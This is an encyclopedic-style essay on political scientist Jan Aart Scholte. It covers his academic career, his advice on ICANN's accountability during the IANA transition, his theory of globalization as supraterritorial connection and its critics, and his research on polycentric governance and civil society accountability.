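# Jan Aart Scholte: his career and his work on globalization and global governance

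## Who is Jan Aart Scholte, and where has he worked?

Jan Aart Scholte is a political scientist who studies globalization and global governance. Since 2020 he has been Professor of Global Transformations and Governance Challenges at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He still held that chair in 2026, the date of the newest article listed in his Leiden staff profile, *Jan Aart Scholte*. In the profile, he says he has spent four decades researching what it means to live in a global world and to govern one. His main general book, *Globalization: A Critical Introduction*, came out in 2000, with a second edition in 2005.

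Global governance covers the rules for worldwide matters, such as the climate, financial markets or the internet, and how states and others make them. Scholars study who makes these rules, whether they achieve anything and why people go along with them. Governments write some of the rules into treaties, but many come from elsewhere, and Scholte has spent much of his career studying the people and organisations outside government that take part in the process. Civil society means associations outside government and business through which people try to shape the rules they live under. Oxfam Novib, the Dutch member of the Oxfam anti-poverty federation, is one example and has funded some of his research. In a multistakeholder organisation, business, civil society, technical experts and often governments make rules together. The one he has studied most closely is the Internet Corporation for Assigned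 Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming and numbering systems so that a web address leads to the same place wherever someone types it.

### Sussex, The Hague and Warwick

Scholte worked at the University of Sussex in England from 1985 to 1996. He received his doctorate there in 1990 and published his first book, *International Relations of Social Change*, in 1993. He then taught at the Institute of Social Studies in The Hague, a graduate school for development studies, in 1997 and 1998. The dates of both posts come from a biography on BBVA OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, and the university pages don't contradict them. The biography is less reliable on his books. It lists a third edition of *Globalization* for 2010, but the University of Gothenburg's *Jan Scholte*, a profile from 2013 or later, still describes that edition as planned.

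He moved from The Hague to the University of Warwick, where he became a professor in the Department of Politics and International Studies. From 2002 to 2007 he was also Co-Director of Warwick's Centre for the Study of Globalisation and Regionalisation (CSGR), alongside its founding director, Richard Higgott. Those dates come from *Directors*, the university's list of everyone who has led the centre. Other sources give him different titles. Aurora's interview *Democratizing Globalization, Globalizing Democracy* (2004) calls him Acting Director, and openDemocracy's *Jan Aart Scholte* calls him director. Co-Director is the safer title, since he used it when he signed the centre's newsletter.

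CSGR opened in 1997 with more than £4.3 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, according to the University of Warwick's *Centre for the Study of Globalisation and Regionalisation*. By late 2005 it had fourteen core staff and about 60 associates, and was coordinating a European research network of 43 institutions. It called itself the oldest and largest academic programme in Europe on its subject.

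Of this work, the Globalization Studies Network most resembles what Scholte did later. CSGR helped to start the network, an association of researchers that first met at Warwick in August 2004. A year later it met in Dakar, in English and French, with 150 delegates from 40 countries, and Scholte chaired its steering committee for the meeting. In CSGR's *Newsletter 14* he reported that holding the conference in Senegal had drawn attention to African writing on globalization that was little known elsewhere, including studies of the Chad-Cameroon pipeline and of digital communications in Niger. From 2008, his Building Global Democracy project used a similar design, with co-conveners across the world's regions.

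At Warwick, he also co-edited *Global Governance*, a journal on multilateralism and international organisations, from 2005 to 2009. The first issue under CSGR's co-editorship was due in January 2006.

### London, Gothenburg and Duisburg-Essen

After serving as Co-Director, Scholte stayed at CSGR as a Professorial Research Fellow. Around 2010, while still working at Warwick, he was also Centennial Professor at the London School of Economics, in its Centre for the Study of Global Governance. The Social Trends Institute, a research foundation that hosted him at a meeting, describes the London chair as part-time.

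He also held shorter visiting positions elsewhere. *Aart Scholte, Jan*, a biography from UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute in Belgium, lists Cornell, Jawaharlal Nehru University in India, Linköping in Sweden, Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda, Moscow State University and the London School of Economics. The Social Trends Institute adds the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. That position would have let him see from the inside the kind of institution he writes about, though the university biographies don't mention it.

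The University of Gothenburg in Sweden awarded Scholte an honorary doctorate in 2010 and made him Professor of Peace and Development in its School of Global Studies in 2013. He led the university's peace and development research, coordinated its doctoral training and taught mostly doctoral students. He seems to have kept a post at Warwick in England for a while, since ICANN listed him in December 2014 as a professor at both universities. While in Sweden, he began co-convening Legitimacy in Global Governance (LegGov), a research programme based at Stockholm University from 2016 to 2021.

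The University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany then made him a co-director of its Centre for Global Cooperation Research, from 2018 according to UNU-CRIS. He was still a professor at Gothenburg at the time. The German post connected him with researchers studying how cooperation across borders happens. Three volumes he co-edited have since appeared in the Routledge Global Cooperation Series, on hegemony, state power over the internet and the governance of digital data.

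### Advising on the IANA transition

Scholte was most directly involved in governing during his Gothenburg years. ICANN performs a set of record-keeping jobs called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. They include keeping the master list of top-level domains such as .org and allocating large blocks of internet addresses. ICANN did this work under a contract with the United States government. In 2014 the responsible agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), announced that it was prepared to let the contract end.

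According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining the Multi-stakeholder Plan for Transitioning the Internet Assigned Number Authority*, the agency required that the replacement not threaten the internet's security and openness, not undermine the bottom-up multistakeholder process, and not put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in the American role. With the US government gone and no other government allowed to step in, somebody still had to be able to hold ICANN's board to account. CircleID's *Parallel Processes*, a commentary from April 2014, referred to an "accountability vacuum" and welcomed ICANN's decision to tie a review of its accountability to the transition.

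A working group drawn from ICANN's constituencies took on the problem. A panel of four experts chose six outside advisors to the group, whom ICANN (2014) announced in December. Scholte was the advisor on global accountability and transparency. The others included Nell Minow, a shareholder advocate, and Ira Magaziner, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. All six served in a personal capacity and were to contribute research, advice and good practice from other institutions.

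A year later, Scholte assessed the group's third draft in *Comments on CCWG-Accountability Third Draft Proposal* (2015). He answered "broadly yes" to whether the plan met the American criteria, but added eight cautions. Several concerned duties the drafters had added late. The draft would have required ICANN to undertake "extensive engagement" with its participants over matters such as annual budgets, but it had 16 lines on engagement and 114 on escalation, the procedure for taking a dispute further. Scholte feared that a handful of activists could use such a loosely defined duty to hold up a budget until the board gave way. He also wanted clearer limits on the right to inspect documents, and asked which human rights the plan covered and under which treaties.

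Scholte also worried about the people who would hold the board to account. The plan gave new powers over the board to "the community", meaning the committees through which businesses, engineers, governments and others take part in ICANN. He supported those checks but asked who would check the community, which could hardly claim to represent the world's internet users while it lacked diversity of region, gender, language and age. He opposed calling face-to-face meetings at 15 days' notice because the people who attended would be well-funded insiders. He compared ICANN paying for independent reviews of its own conduct to a defendant financing their own trial, and suggested an arm's-length trust fund instead.

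This document is cautious for someone who had spent years arguing for more public accountability. In it, Scholte is as worried about capture and deadlock as about an unchecked board. It is less clear how far the working group followed his advice. The episode also bears on his later research, because he and Hortense Jongen went on to run a large study of how people regard ICANN, whose reforms he had advised on and broadly endorsed.

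### Leiden and the "global lens"

Two institutes from different faculties at Leiden University, one for political science and the other for security and global affairs, share Scholte's current chair equally. This suits his job of getting researchers from different disciplines to work together. He leads Global Transformations and Governance Challenges (GTGC), one of nine interdisciplinary programmes that the university launched in 2020.

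GTGC studies how people govern global changes, such as ecological change, pandemics, new technology and shifts in power between states, and how they might govern them better. Leiden University's *About the Global Transformations and Governance Challenges Programme* describes an approach that combines law, the humanities and the social sciences and traces connections between local, national, regional and global affairs. GTGC is a network with a small core. Leiden University's *Global Transformations and Governance Challenges* lists more than 200 affiliated researchers and 20 seed projects, and the programme has brought three permanent academic posts to the university. It has also held annual conferences for 200 to 300 researchers. In 2025 it helped organise a Just Peace Festival in The Hague, where it held seven public dialogues with about 500 participants.

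Scholte made this case in Leiden University's *New professor calls for more research with a ‘global lens’*, an interview before his inaugural lecture. He complained that people discuss worldwide problems as if they were national ones. Dutch debate about coronavirus or migration, he said, focused on measures within the Netherlands or Europe and paid little attention to a global strategy. He gave the internet as another example, since people spend hours online without knowing that ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, do much of the governing. Researchers using a global lens would start from the full reach of a problem and look for everyone who makes rules about it. This was also an argument for the kind of programme he had just taken over, and it does not show that a global response works better than a national one in any given case.

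He delivered the lecture, "Governing a (Better) Global World", on 4 February 2022. New professors at Dutch universities formally accept their chairs with such a lecture, which is why he gave it two years after he started. *Jan Aart Scholte* (Schraders and Poos, 2022), a Dutch interview that draws on the lecture, outlines his theory. In his account, governing worldwide change involves rules, actors, networks, practices and underlying orders. The rules include not only laws but also guidelines, certifications, ratings and rankings, and most of them never pass through a parliament. Power over the rules depends partly on how capable the actors are and partly on deeper forces, which different theorists identify as capitalism, patriarchy, the balance between states and much else. Scholte doubted that scholars would ever agree on which of these forces matters most.

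Scholte argued that global governance needs to become both more effective and more legitimate. He said it usually falls well short of its aims because it lacks staff, money, data and vision, and that technology was changing much faster than the means of governing it. Institutions also struggle to raise money or win compliance when people do not believe in their right to rule. He proposed public education as part of the remedy, because people cannot grant legitimacy to a body they have never heard of. Familiarity does not guarantee approval, though. In the same interview, he named the well-known International Monetary Fund as a body in which people have strikingly little confidence.

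Scholte did not think the old liberal vision of international cooperation would be enough to win people over, though he wanted to keep parts of it, such as human rights and the peaceful settlement of disputes. He also rejected the nationalist reaction against it. By then, that reaction had made people question the future of globalization, which he discussed in November 2022 in the Cleveringa Lecture at the Netherlands Embassy in London, titled "Afgelopen met de globalisering" ("Is globalisation finished?").

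## What does Scholte mean by globalization, and does his definition hold up?

A wave of tariffs could end globalization if the word means free trade, but tariffs matter much less if it means that people across the planet can deal with one another instantly. Scholte's textbook *Globalization: A Critical Introduction* therefore starts with the definition and builds its account of causes, consequences and policy on it. Shaw (2009), in a *review of Jan Aart Scholte, Globalization, 2000*, called the first edition the most accessible textbook yet on the subject.

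Scholte reworked the definition for the second edition in a working paper, *What Is Globalization?* (Scholte, 2002). He took the spread of the word itself as a clue that something had changed in the world, because he doubted that so many people would adopt a new term by accident. Jeremy Bentham coined "international" in the 1780s, and Scholte thought it caught on because nation-states and the dealings between them were growing. "Globalization" entered an American dictionary in 1961, and by 2002 languages from Arabic to Timorese had a word for it. But words can also spread because they are fashionable, so he still had to show that "globalization" described something older words missed.

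### Four meanings he rejects

That requirement is the test Scholte applied to four common uses of the term. He found all of them redundant.

Internationalization is the growth of transactions and interdependence between countries. Most attempts to measure globalization track this growth. The economist Dani Rodrik, for example, used a country's current account as a share of its national output. Researchers who define globalization this way often note that trade, direct investment and permanent migration were proportionally as high in the late nineteenth century as a hundred years later. Scholte used this finding, which he did not dispute, as an argument against the definition, because people had made sense of those earlier flows without any concept of globalization.

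Liberalization means that governments remove restrictions on movement between countries, such as tariffs, capital controls and visa rules. Scholte agreed that this had helped globalization, but pointed out that people had argued about free markets for centuries without the new word. He also objected on political grounds that equating globalization with liberalization implies that neoliberalism, the programme of free trade, privatization and deregulation, is the only way to run a more global world. He argued that most "anti-globalization" protesters opposed that programme and wanted a different kind of globalization.

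Some people use "globalization" to mean universalization, the spread of things such as business suits and Barbie dolls to every inhabited place. This kind of spread is very old, as the history of migration and the world religions shows. People who use the word this way also tend to assume that cultures are becoming alike. Scholte thought connections could just as well produce variety, and cited young people in Frankfurt who combined American hip-hop with their North African and Turkish heritages.

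He was more sympathetic to those who see globalization as westernization, meaning the spread of capitalism, industry and other modern Western institutions at the expense of local cultures. He accepted that Western organizations had promoted globalization eagerly and that some of the results deserved to be called imperialism. But he argued that colonization is much older than the recent growth in global connections, and that those connections could in principle spread Buddhist or Islamic ways of life instead.

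### Supraterritorial connections

Scholte defines globalization as the spread of two kinds of social connection. Transplanetary connections, which have existed for centuries, link people anywhere on earth as inhabitants of a single place. Supraterritorial connections are fairly recent and largely unconstrained by territorial distance and borders.

Scholte described territory as a grid of longitude, latitude and altitude. A place is a point on the grid, distance is the length between two points, and a border is a line around a group of points. A connection is supraterritorial when the grid explains little about it. It may reach people all over the planet at the same time, as a televised moon landing did, or link any two points instantly, as a telephone call does.

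Faster transport alone does not meet Scholte's definition of globalization. Marco Polo took years to cross Eurasia, while by 1850 a ship could sail from South East Asia to North West Europe in 59 days. But the ship still had to cover the distance and cross borders, whereas a phone call connects as easily across an ocean as across a street. Scholte considered this a difference in kind, and asked whether it might eventually be as important as the earlier rise of territorial geography.

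Scholte then qualified the claim heavily. He argued that territory still matters, because jets need runways, every internet user is in a physical place, and an exporter in India could spend months on paperwork. The global is one aspect of social life and is always mixed with the national and the local. Global relations are not inherently more alienating than local ones, since neighbours on a city street may not know each other's names. Access is also very unequal, and when he wrote, hundreds of millions of poor people had never made a telephone call. Even technical standards involve power, as when the British and French governments competed to have the prime meridian run through their capitals.

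The definition also has consequences for research. Scholte called the habit of dividing the world into countries before studying it "methodological territorialism", as when sociologists study Bolivian society and literary scholars study Indonesian literature. He thought this had been a reasonable shortcut when borders and distance shaped most large-scale social life. It works badly for problems such as ozone depletion. His later call for a "global lens" at Leiden grew out of the same criticism.

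The main change between the editions is that the definition gained a second layer. In 2000 Scholte equated globalization with deterritorialization, meaning the spread of supraterritorial relations alone. In the 2005 edition he put the older and broader transplanetary connections first, treated supraterritoriality as a special case of them, and described globalization as a "respatialization" of social life. This made the definition easier to defend against historians, who could point to worldwide trade and empires long before the telephone.

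### One currency trade, five meanings

Suppose a bank in London sells dollars to a bank in Tokyo for yen over an electronic trading system. Someone who equates globalization with internationalization sees a cross-border deal between Britain and Japan. Someone who equates it with liberalization cares most that neither government forbids the deal or limits the sum. Someone who equates it with universalization notices that dealing rooms in many cities now have much the same equipment and routines. A critic of westernization would notice the American currency and the capitalist finance behind the trade.

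All of these descriptions are true. Scholte's definition adds how the price forms. Dealers in many cities respond to the same rate at the same moment, so the market has no single location, and the nearly 10,000 kilometres between the two banks make almost no difference to the trade. If the buyer were another London bank on the same street, the deal would cross no border, and a measure of internationalization would leave it out. Scholte's concept would include it, because the two banks would still be trading in the same worldwide market at the same price.

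A currency trade still depends on places, since particular states issue the dollar and the yen, and the dealers work in particular cities under particular laws. Scholte accepted this, writing that global finance always "touches down" somewhere. A currency trade is also an unusually favourable example for him. A shipment of rice between two countries would be just as international but far less supraterritorial.

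Scholte used the size of the currency market as evidence of the change. Average daily trading rose from $15 billion in 1973 to $1,490 billion in 1998. It then fell to $1,210 billion in 2001, partly because the euro had replaced several national currencies and ended the trade between them. The euro reduced this trade without making Europeans less connected. Trading volume is therefore a poor measure of what Scholte wanted to show, because it counts exchanges between currencies, most of which belong to single countries.

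### Causes, consequences and policy

Scholte explains globalization through production, governance, identity and knowledge together, rather than through a single cause such as technology or free trade. In the working paper he traced its recent growth mainly to capitalist production, bureaucratic government, automation and rationalist knowledge, meaning the modern confidence in science and calculation. In his view, liberal economic policy had often played a significant part but not a necessary one. Identity matters because people who think of the earth as one place, or feel loyalty to a group scattered across it, have reasons to build links regardless of borders.

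These causes are easier to see in the currency market. Banks look for profit, governments lift exchange controls, engineers build the networks, and dealers learn to treat the world as one market. If any of these were missing, the market would be smaller or slower. It is harder to say how much each one contributed, and a list this broad doesn't help much to rank them.

Scholte also treats social space as both a cause and an effect. He argued that as supraterritorial connections spread, governing moved away from a near-exclusive focus on the state towards many layers of authority, an idea he later developed as polycentric governing. In his account, nationality also lost its near-monopoly on large-scale loyalty, and finance, information and communications grew relative to farming, mining and traditional manufacturing. He qualified these claims with the words "near-exclusive" and "relative",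 and states and nations remain in his account alongside other sources of authority and loyalty.

The book assesses the consequences of globalization in terms of human security, social justice and democracy, and Scholte found them mixed. He held that globalization empowers some people and disempowers others. Indigenous peoples, for instance, had used United Nations procedures and electronic media to defend their cultures, while languages were disappearing at a worrying rate. He wanted policy to take a different course from the neoliberal one of the previous quarter-century, since he did not regard the speed or direction of globalization as inevitable.

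To make room for that choice, he separated globalization from the harms that came with it. He blamed cultural imperialism, where it existed, largely on Western modernity and not on globalization as such. But he also named the forces of modernity as the main causes of globalization, which makes the separation less clear. One can imagine worldwide connections without Western dominance, but the existing ones developed alongside it.

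### Rosenberg's critique

Justin Rosenberg, an international relations scholar at Sussex, where Scholte had worked until 1996, attacked this approach in *The Follies of Globalisation Theory* (2000), with Scholte as one of his main targets. Rosenberg distinguished between a theory of globalization and globalization theory. A theory of globalization explains why worldwide connections spread, and the causes can be anything from capitalism to cheap telephones. Globalization theory uses that spread to explain other changes in society. Rosenberg objected that this turns an outcome into its own explanation. He also argued that it led theorists to overstate how far social space had changed, since the change had to be large enough to explain so much else.

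Rosenberg (2005), in *Globalization Theory: A Post Mortem*, treated the approach as dead. He found basic flaws in it as a general social theory, as a historical account of modern international relations and as a guide to events. He attributed the rise and fall of "globalization" to the particular circumstances of the 1990s. *International Politics*, which published the article, ran a set of responses later that year, including *Rosenberg's ode to Bauer, Kinkel and Willich* by Lawson (2005) and "Premature Obituaries" by Scholte.

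By then Scholte already had answers to some of these charges. In the working paper he had cited Rosenberg on "globaloney" and agreed that sceptics were right to demand a clear concept, though he suspected many objectors of laziness or a stake in orthodox theory. His account of causes also answers the simplest version of the circularity charge, because it attributes globalization to capitalism, bureaucracy and rationalist knowledge, not to globalization itself. An effect can also act on its causes without making the argument circular. For example, when governments lift exchange controls, currency markets grow, and large currency markets then make controls harder to restore.

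A subtler version of the charge still holds. Scholte counted regulatory agencies that coordinate across the world among his examples of supraterritoriality. He then wrote that governance had become more diffuse under the influence of growing globality. The second claim is partly true by definition, because some of the new governance is part of what he calls globality. To show a real effect, he would need to measure the connections separately from the institutions they are supposed to change. Elsewhere he wrote that the end of territorialism had "gone hand in hand with" the decline of nationalism. That wording avoids the problem but leaves open what caused what.

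Scholte's qualifications answer the charge of exaggeration fairly well. He writes that the present world is "globalizing, not totally globalized", so he is not claiming the end of geography. He did claim the end of territorialism, however, and the more he conceded to territory, the less his position differed from that of a moderate sceptic. Rosenberg's claim that globalization's moment had passed is a weaker objection, because a change in intellectual fashion or trade policy would not by itself undo the connections Scholte was describing.

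Rosenberg later changed his argument. In *International Relations — The 'Higher Bullshit'*, Rosenberg (2007) argued that globalization theory shared a fault with classical social theory, because neither had made relations between societies part of its explanation of historical development. He proposed to correct this with Leon Trotsky's idea of uneven and combined development, which holds that societies develop at different speeds and affect one another as they develop. The idea explains how tsarist Russia came to have modern factories under an old monarchy. On this view, "the international" is a basic part of social life and is not fading away.

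This objection is harder for Scholte to answer. He acknowledged that globalization was uneven, but mostly to warn that access to it was unequal. One of his own examples suggests that unevenness between territories can also drive supraterritorial connections. He cited call centres in India that serve customers in North America as a case of instant communication across any distance. Telephone links make these centres possible, but lower wages in India give companies a reason to build them.

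### How new is the change?

Scholte's objection to universalization also applies to part of his own definition. He dismissed universalization partly because it was ancient and nobody had needed a new word for it, but by his own account transplanetary connections are centuries old too. The case for new vocabulary therefore rests on supraterritoriality, which he admitted was the less extensive part of the trend. Other writers had already found words for that. The philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote of "distancelessness" in 1950, and the sociologist Manuel Castells of a "space of flows" in 1989. Scholte cited both as support for his observation, which they are, but they also weaken his claim that no other vocabulary captures it.

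Some of his examples also blur this distinction. He counted jet travel as supraterritorial because a plane can reach any part of the world within twenty-four hours. But a plane still crosses territory, though very fast, and the trip can take up to a day rather than "no time". He also mentioned that people around the world reputedly drink 3,000 cups of Nescafé every second. This looks more like universalization, because the drinkers have no dealings with one another.

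*The Third Wave in Globalisation Theory* places Scholte's second edition among works in which new technology makes globalization seem a recent development, from after the 1960s or the 1980s. That description fits supraterritoriality but oversimplifies his definition as a whole. Even supraterritoriality has a longer history, since Scholte himself dated the technology to the intercontinental telegraph lines of the mid-nineteenth century, which already let traders learn distant prices quickly. After about 1950, the change was mostly in how many people had such connections and how much they used them. That change was large, but it looks more like a difference of degree than he suggested.

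The sceptics Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson went further in *Globalization in Question*. They treated a global economy as an especially intense form of an international one and doubted that it yet existed. Scholte could reply that they had ruled out anything new by definition, because they looked only at flows between countries. But his own evidence has the same limitation. He conceded that researchers mostly had to infer global connections from international statistics, and his figures for trade, foreign investment and air travel all count crossings of national borders.

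Ben Rosamond, a colleague at Warwick, saw a similar difficulty on both sides. In *Disciplinarity and the political economy of transformation* (2006), he pointed out that a call to rebuild social science around globalization assumes that the world is already globalizing. Scholars who describe a borderless world may even help to bring it about. But if Scholte is right about methodological territorialism, researchers who rely on national data will tend to reach sceptical conclusions whatever is happening. The disagreement has lasted, and in *On globalization in a post-globalization era*, Roudometof still found respondents divided between fellow travellers and critics of the globalization paradigm. In 2002, Scholte proposed developing distinctively global measures. For currency trading, that would mean counting deals between two banks on the same London street as well as those between London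 and Tokyo.

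## Who governs a global world, and can civil society hold them to account?

No single authority governs the currency market. A bank that sells dollars for yen works under national banking laws, capital standards from a committee of supervisors in Basel, a voluntary code of conduct and the private rules of its trading platform. Scholte calls this kind of arrangement polycentric governing, in which many interacting public and private centres of authority, from local to global, make rules without any one in charge. He set out the idea with Frank Gadinger, a colleague at the Duisburg-Essen research centre, in *Polycentrism* (Gadinger and Scholte, 2023), which brought together political scientists, lawyers, sociologists and others who had been writing about the same situation under different names.

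### Many rule-makers and no final arbiter

These theorists disagree about much, but Gadinger and Scholte noticed that they describe present-day governing in similar terms. It happens at local, national, regional and global scales at once. Companies, foundations and online platforms do some of it alongside governments. Authority is spread among many bodies and keeps shifting. Several bodies often claim authority over the same issue, it may be unclear which outranks which, and none has the final say.

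The modern state, by contrast, is a public body with a formal constitution, a hierarchy, a centre and a fixed territory, so when two ministries clash, a cabinet or a court can settle the dispute. A world government would extend this structure to the whole planet. Polycentric governing has no cabinet or court with authority over all the bodies involved. States remain part of it, often in leading roles, but they also work through international organisations, networks of officials and partnerships with companies, which can come to act independently of the states.

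The editors, Gadinger and Scholte, preferred "polycentric" to alternatives such as "fragmented" because it suggests order as well as dispersal. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1951 about social systems with many decision centres under one overarching set of rules. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom later developed a narrower theory of "polycentricity", about how independent groups can organise to provide public goods. Gadinger and Scholte use the term more broadly and keep their usage separate from the Ostroms' theory.

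Their contributors disagree about where the order comes from. Different camps emphasise organisations, law, everyday routines such as security checks, or deep social structures. Scholte had combined much the same elements in his Leiden lecture, and he and Gadinger recommend studying all of them together. A researcher studying a financial crisis, for example, would map the actors, laws, routines and dominant norms, and then trace how they combined. Because the editors don't say which usually matters most, their scheme is a useful checklist but a weak explanation, much like Scholte's earlier list of the causes of globalization.

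Gadinger and Scholte acknowledge that the idea may exaggerate how new the situation is, since Nina Schneider found similar arrangements in earlier periods. They also acknowledge that nearly all of the theory comes from Europe and North America. Tamirace Fakhoury and Rosalba Icaza used refugee camps in Lebanon to show its Eurocentric leanings. Gadinger and Scholte admit that their own project left out indigenous and religious ways of knowing.

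They also accept a warning from two contributors, Jothie Rajah and Henk Overbeek, that talk of many centres can distract from large inequalities of power. They advise readers to be wary when bureaucrats, consultants and politicians start using the word. Rajah wrote about a land grab in Mubende, Uganda, where proper legal authorities may have made the laws, but applying them brought violence to local people. Telling people who have lost land that authority is dispersed is little use to them, because they need to know who can put it right.

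### Why nobody answers for the result

*Global governance, accountability and civil society* (Scholte, 2012) describes accountability as the processes by which an actor answers for its conduct to the people it affects. Scholte's earlier article, *Civil Society and Democratically Accountable Global Governance*, calls democracy a continual correction of mistakes. In democratic states, rulers who do harm owe the public explanations, compensation and sometimes their resignations, and the public can remove them if the harm is bad enough.

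Polycentric governing makes each of these steps harder. Gadinger and Scholte mention an airline passenger who is refused boarding. The airline's staff may be acting on a government's list, and they may have matched the passenger to it using a private firm's software and a travel document that follows international standards. Each organization involved can truthfully say it controlled only part of the decision. The passenger can vote against one government at most, and it may not be the one that keeps the list.

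In a 2004 interview with Aurora, Scholte gave three reasons for the lack of democracy in global affairs: most people know little about how globalization is governed, the institutions that govern it offer few meaningful ways to take part, and inequalities of class, gender, race and country give some people far more voice than others. He thought civil society groups could help with all three by informing the public, opening up institutions and pressing for resources to be shared more equally. He wanted to find out what these groups had done in practice.

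### Thirteen institutions

*Building Global Democracy? Civil Society and Accountable Global Governance* (2011), which Scholte edited, was his most systematic attempt to find out. Scholte (2011), in *Building Global Democracy?*, divides the record into four parts:

- **Transparency:** the people an institution affects can see what it is doing.
- **Consultation:** it takes their views and needs into account throughout the making of a policy.
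- **Monitoring and evaluation:** somebody checks whether it does what it promised.
- **Correction and redress:** when it causes harm, it changes course, and somebody pays, through compensation or resignation for example.

An institution may publish its documents and hold hearings, yet offer no redress to the people it has harmed.

Specialists applied this framework to thirteen cases. Six were conventional intergovernmental organisations: the United Nations (UN), the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Commonwealth and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference. The others were the OECD, the G8, the Asia-Europe Meeting, the climate change regime, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, ICANN and the World Fair Trade Organization. This range is a strength of the book, because a result that held only for the UN would be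 of little use in understanding a private body such as ICANN. But the specialists developed their own understandings of the main concepts, so comparisons between the cases rest on informed judgement rather than a common scale. The chapter on the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, for instance, considers what accountability means in Islam.

Scholte summarised the results at a 2012 session, described in the Bretton Woods Project's *Making global governance accountable* (2012). He said civil society was highly involved in the Global Fund and the Commonwealth but had been less successful at the IMF and the WTO.

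The Global Fund pays for health programmes in poorer countries. Civil society groups helped create it, hold voting seats on its board, and sit on the national committees that apply for its grants. They can therefore question a decision before the Fund makes it, whereas groups dealing with most other institutions have to protest afterwards. Even so, the chapter on the Fund ends with a list of things to improve, including more money for civil society participation and better representation of the wider groups that board members speak for.

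The IMF often attaches conditions to its loans that affect taxes and public services. Its record on accountability is poor, though it has made some progress. Scholte recalled that as late as the mid-1990s outsiders could not obtain a chart of its internal organisation, and said that its transparency had since improved enormously. Other speakers at the session described areas with less progress. Karla Chaman, who worked at the IMF, said that the same people kept coming to its consultations. Jo-Marie Griesgraber of New Rules for Global Finance, a campaign group, complained that the IMF's executive board answered to no one and waited for management to tell it what to do. Despite the greater transparency, it was still hard to hold anyone at the IMF responsible for a mistake.

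Scholte advised the IMF as well as studying it. According to the University of Warwick's *Civil Society and Global Governance*, he drafted the IMF's 2003 staff guide on relations with civil society, and IMF representatives in Congo, Malawi, Mozambique and Nigeria improved those relations after he visited in 2008 and 2009. The university wrote this account to show national assessors that its research had influence, so it had reason to describe his role generously. His access gave him unusual knowledge of the IMF and a stake in the idea that better dialogue works. That stake makes his low rating of the IMF more credible.

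Scholte concluded that civil society has a real effect on the accountability of global institutions but does not come close to making up for the lack of global elections and parliaments. Groups rarely succeed alone, and they work through national parliaments, the media and sympathetic governments. This is believable, but it makes civil society's own contribution hard to measure, because these allies might have acted anyway. Griesgraber gave a clearer example of its influence. Her side obtained poor-quality papers from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, and exposing them led to a rewrite.

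The explanations in the book's conclusion range from the personal qualities of the people involved to the procedures of the institutions, the capacities of civil society groups and deeper social structures. But each chapter covers a single institution or regime, so the book does not address a difficulty that arises in polycentric governing, where several of them share responsibility. Making all thirteen institutions more accountable would not necessarily make the whole system accountable, because if campaigners make one body more open, governments and companies may take the contested decision to another. Gadinger and Scholte later listed this practice, known as forum shopping, among the problems that organisational theorists study.

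### Who elected the campaigners?

Campaign group leaders are unelected, and some officials and governments think citizens should deal with international institutions only through their own states. John Garrison of the World Bank described that view at the 2012 session. He noted that a UN panel had disagreed and wanted formal places for civil society, but he doubted that such groups would ever sit on the Bank's board, since they were stakeholders, not shareholders.

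Dividing accountability into four parts partly answers this objection. A civil society group, like a journalist, does not need a mandate from voters to get a document released or to show that a promised clinic was never built. The objection is much stronger when groups make decisions themselves, because it then matters more whom they represent. They do this on the board of the Global Fund, which is one of the most successful cases.

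Scholte has never held that civil society is inherently democratic. In the 2004 interview he said that it could be as middle-class, white, urban and male-dominated as the society around it, and that many groups demanded accountability from others while paying little attention to their own. In the 2011 study he confirmed that engagement tended to favour people who were already powerful, such as those in the global North, men and the professional classes, especially over grassroots movements. Sasha Jesperson, who reviewed the book for a London School of Economics blog, named northern dominance and the groups' own mixed accountability among its main conclusions.

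Sheela Patel of Slum Dwellers International, a network of organisations of the urban poor, called herself and other professional advocates "seat-warmers" for community leaders who had fought evictions but could not yet speak in such forums. She wanted development officials to learn the language of poor communities instead of requiring the reverse. Her criticism is harder to address than the one about elections, because an institution can consult more groups and still hear only from people who already speak its language.

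Institutions can also use consultation for their own ends. In her chapter on the UN, Kerstin Martens argued that the organisation's formal channels let it control how groups take part and how much effect they have. In response, Scholte asked what accountability is for. It may reform an institution, but it may also entrench one that is failing, and some activists would rather weaken such a body to make room for an alternative. He did not claim that civil society could settle that choice, and he left open whether the remedy was more civil society, other instruments of accountability or both.

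### From the study to Building Global Democracy

The study behind the book began in 2006 on small grants, including $15,000 from the Ford Foundation, and preceded the programme that shares the book's name. UNPA Campaign's *New research programme on global democracy established* calls the study the pilot for the Building Global Democracy programme and reports that the team presented its findings at the UN in November 2008. The Ford Foundation approved $520,000 for the full programme in December 2007, and its final grant of $500,000 ran until August 2012. Scholte dates the programme from 2008 to 2014, so some of the work seems to have continued after the main funding ended.

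The programme's five projects dealt with ideas of global democracy, citizen learning, the inclusion of excluded people in policymaking, the redistribution of resources, and democracy across cultures. Several of them match problems Scholte had described in 2004, and the project on inclusion took up the pilot's most uncomfortable finding. The programme held workshops in Cairo, Delhi and Rio de Janeiro and distributed more than 3,000 printed toolkits for practitioners. This is evidence that it reached people, but it does not show whether any institution became more democratic as a result.

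### After liberal democracy

The programme also changed Scholte's view of the problem. The 2011 book was mostly about making existing institutions accountable to organised citizens. In *Reinventing global democracy*, Scholte (2014) argued that modern ideas of democracy, whether they relied on states or on cosmopolitan institutions, were inadequate for a global society.

In *After Liberal Global Democracy*, Scholte (2019) defined democracy as "people's power", in which everyone a decision affects has due participation in it and control over it. Multiparty elections, individual rights and an active civil society are one way to achieve this, but societies have found others. The article came after Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, when many opponents of the liberal order wanted to retreat behind national borders. Scholte thought that was unworkable, because climate change, disease and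 finance would remain global. He wanted a global order that was no longer liberal.

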